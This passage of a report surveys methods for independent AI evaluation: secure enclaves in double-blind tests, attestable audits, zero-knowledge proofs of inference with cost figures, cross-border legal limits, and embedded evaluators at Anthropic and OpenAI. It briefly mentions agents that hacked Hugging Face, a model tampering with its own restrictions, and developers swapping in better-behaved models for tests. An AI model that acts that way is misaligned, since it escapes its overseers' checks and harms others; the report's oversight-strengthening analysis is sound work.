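Google DeepMind took that further step with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in two tests announced in August 2026. One test, with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts from AILuminate, an MLCommons safety benchmark, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. These prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. In the other test, Singapore's institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

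The evaluators could read the model's answers, but Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. The evaluators therefore had more information than the organisers of the brain-tumour challenge, who received mostly scores from MedPerf. But this makes it harder for Google to fix its model, because evaluators have to reveal a prompt to show what went wrong, and then can't safely reuse it. Google also can't check how the answers were marked.

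The code that runs Gemini is also secret, so AVERI could not read all of it. OpenMined's partial solution lets the developer hide parts of its code while a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Google couldn't use this for all of Gemini's code without replacing its own components with open-source ones, which would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted the risk.

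AVERI and Singapore's institute also had to trust Google more than an enclave's user normally trusts a cloud company. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer work together against the user. In the 2024 pilot the cloud company was Microsoft, which owned neither the model nor the questions. In 2026 Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders also could not exactly reproduce Google's builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. Nothing suggests that Google abused its position, and reading the prompts would have been much harder than reading an API's logs. Still, Google's statement that it "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is too strong, because the enclave ran Google code that no outsider had fully inspected.

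Trask and colleagues don't report any scores, so their results can't be compared with those of an ordinary API test. The model was small and more than a year old, and it ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need dozens of such chips with encrypted connections between them, and the 2024 pilot team warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. The researchers' next goal is to test across many chips.

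Demand for such methods will probably grow. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). NIST is working with OpenMined on ways to test AI while protecting both developers' models and other organisations' data.

### The cost of attested benchmarks and mathematical proofs

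An enclave can prove which model file it tested, but not that customers later get the same file. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to solve this problem. After a test, the enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result, and publishes it in a public log. A customer who uses the model in another enclave can then check that it is the same model that got the published score.

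Their prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's enclaves. These enclaves could not use graphics chips, so the model ran on ordinary processors and the team had to compress it. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and also ran the tests without an enclave:

| | Enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, graphics chip |
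|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. The total was 48 times the cost of using a graphics chip, mainly because ordinary processors run language models slowly. The model on the graphics chip was also uncompressed, which probably explains much of its higher accuracy. If a developer had only the compressed version audited but sold the uncompressed one, the certificate would cover a somewhat different model from the one being sold.

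Enclaves that include graphics chips should have much lower overhead, but estimates vary. Schnabl and colleagues expected it to fall to about five times the normal cost. Nvidia says the H100 loses less than 5% of its performance when used in an enclave. The reports on both of OpenMined's pilots cite Nvidia's figure, but neither includes a measurement from the pilot itself.

Zero-knowledge proofs can show which model produced an answer without relying on a chip's manufacturer. They let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. The developer commits to a set of weights by publishing something like a fingerprint of them. For each answer, the developer then produces a short proof that it came from those weights. Others can check the proof without seeing the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto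 and colleagues, 2024) used this method to certify models' accuracy and fairness on public test data. According to Schnabl and colleagues, it was orders of magnitude slower.

The method has since become practical to try on larger language models. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. If costs rose in proportion, a $50,000 test would cost between $3.5 million and $4.75 million.

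A tester may not need a proof for every answer. Suppose a developer secretly used a better-behaved model for 5% of 10,000 answers. If the tester then demanded proofs for 100 answers chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Proving 1% of the answers would nearly double the cost of the test. The developer must not know in advance which answers the tester will choose, and must keep the records needed to prove any of them.

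With these proofs, the developer still sees the questions, because it has to run the model on each prompt to produce the answer and the proof. The proofs are more useful against a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper or safer model. For example, two institutes could use them to confirm that a hosting company had given both the same model.

### Whether an enclave avoids conflicts of jurisdiction

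Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that the method allows rigorous independent tests "without compromising data sovereignty or security". This goes too far, because an enclave is a physical machine, and the law of the country where it stands still applies. If Japan's institute tested an American model, something would have to cross a border wherever the machine was:

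| Location of the enclave | What crosses a border on the way in | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Encrypted test questions | Whether Japanese law lets the data leave |
| Japan | Encrypted weights | Whether American law lets the weights leave |
| Singapore | Both | Both |

Encrypting personal data doesn't generally exempt it from data protection law, because the tester can still decrypt it. A hospital in Lyon that sent patients' records to an enclave in Virginia would probably still need one of the GDPR's legal routes for the transfer, although the enclave might count as one of the required technical safeguards. Encryption helps even less with a strict localisation law, because Chinese road footage sent to Virginia has left China whether or not anyone there can read it. The American rule on bulk health data explicitly covers encrypted records. Classified nuclear questions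 have to stay inside the government's security boundary, so an ordinary commercial enclave couldn't hold them.

An enclave is more useful against demands for disclosure. If an American court ordered a cloud company to hand over a foreign institute's test questions, the company could provide only encrypted data.

But this still depends on the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer not working together. Companies usually have little reason to attack their own customers, but a government might be able to order them to. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, as are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the US government made a manufacturer certify a fake enclave and a cloud company run it, a foreign tester might not be able to tell. It is unclear whether American law would allow such an order, and most test questions would not be worth stealing this way. A foreign government with secret cyber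 tests would have more reason to worry, as would an American developer asked to send its weights to an enclave in Beijing.

Enclaves can also be attacked. In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers a secret from indirect evidence, such as how long a computation takes. A memory-aliasing attack makes the processor treat two addresses as the same piece of memory. Manufacturers can fix many flaws, and testers can refuse to use outdated versions, but neither helps if an attacker has already copied the weights. sysdesign-wiki's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026) quotes Google's researchers as writing that "new side-channel vulnerabilities are expected to be discovered".

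Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so each reader can rely on the one they trust. For example, a Chinese reader might trust a Chinese chip, while an American reader might trust an American one. This would make the result more credible but a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave would be enough to expose the model or the questions.

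Sending encrypted weights abroad might still count as an export. American export regulations exempt some unclassified software and technology that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, and weights on their way to a Japanese enclave might qualify. But the enclave has to decrypt the weights to run them, and it isn't clear that the exemption would still apply then.

An enclave would have made no difference under the June 2026 order, which covered foreign users even if they never saw the weights. Governments could also stop a test by ordering whoever rents out the enclave to turn the machine off, even though that provider can't read what is inside.

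### Tests that are hard to run as agreed code

Enclaves work best with a fixed list of questions, but experts looking for dangerous abilities often read one answer before deciding what to try next. Ordinary conversation should still be possible, because the two sides could approve a program that lets an expert send new prompts throughout a session. But if the expert wants to add a tool or examine the model's internal state in a new way, both sides have to approve new code. In the 2024 pilot, writing and approving the code took about 27 minutes. At that rate, 20 changes would take nine hours, with staff from both organisations present throughout.

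Agents are even harder to test in an enclave. AISI's cyber tests need a simulated network and sometimes internet access, but an enclave protects secrets partly by restricting what can leave it. The simulated network could run inside the enclave, but both sides would then have much more software to review. Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves could one day make such tests safer, because the machine would halt if a model tampered with its own restrictions. That would require checks throughout the test, since a hash taken at the start doesn't reveal later changes.

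Even a perfect enclave would let testers examine only the model they were given. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. These risks also depend on how well the company monitors the model and responds to warnings. Apollo tests models for signs of deception and stands to gain from more access, but its argument is sound because a tester has to see a company at work to judge how it handles its models.

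### Sending testers to the developer

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this as the first step in a plan to control the pace of AI development.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so independent experts should see it and publish their conclusions. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire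 as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

The terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited access to training, evaluations and internal use | A few models, with their raw reasoning, and selected evaluations and transcripts |
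| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | Public reports, including on the limits of its access | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

The row on publication draws partly on Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's offer. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the team can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused, and the full report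 will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce is not accepting payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

The right to redact can remove much of the evidence behind a published assessment. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain where redactions affected them, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. But they can't judge that evidence for themselves, and METR said much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

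An earlier, much shorter visit left more of the evidence public. In August, two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions marked in the text.

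Embedded evaluators usually avoid sending weights or company records abroad because they examine them at the developer's offices, but the evaluators' nationality can matter. Transluce's published terms have no rule about nationality, but OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security. A foreign evaluator may also need a visa, and showing them controlled technology would count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Apollo Research was founded in London, so this could easily affect members of its team.

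The June order covered even Anthropic's own foreign researchers, so it would have barred an embedded evaluator from Britain or Canada. No such order was in force when the evaluators arrived in October, but a new one could suddenly remove part of a team. An evaluator who takes notes home may also be exporting their contents.

Embedding is also less useful to a foreign government that wants to keep its test questions secret. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named are companies and non-profits, not government institutes. Even if Japan's institute could send someone, the developer might be able to see any test they ran on its machines. An enclave can hide the questions, but it gives the tester little insight into how the company works.

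The two methods could be combined. An embedded evaluator could inspect the secret code that runs a model, confirm that the weights matched the version on sale, and give hashes of the code and weights to an institute abroad. The institute could then send its questions to an enclave running exactly that code and those weights. In the Gemini test, this might have let someone AVERI trusted check the code that AVERI couldn't inspect from outside.
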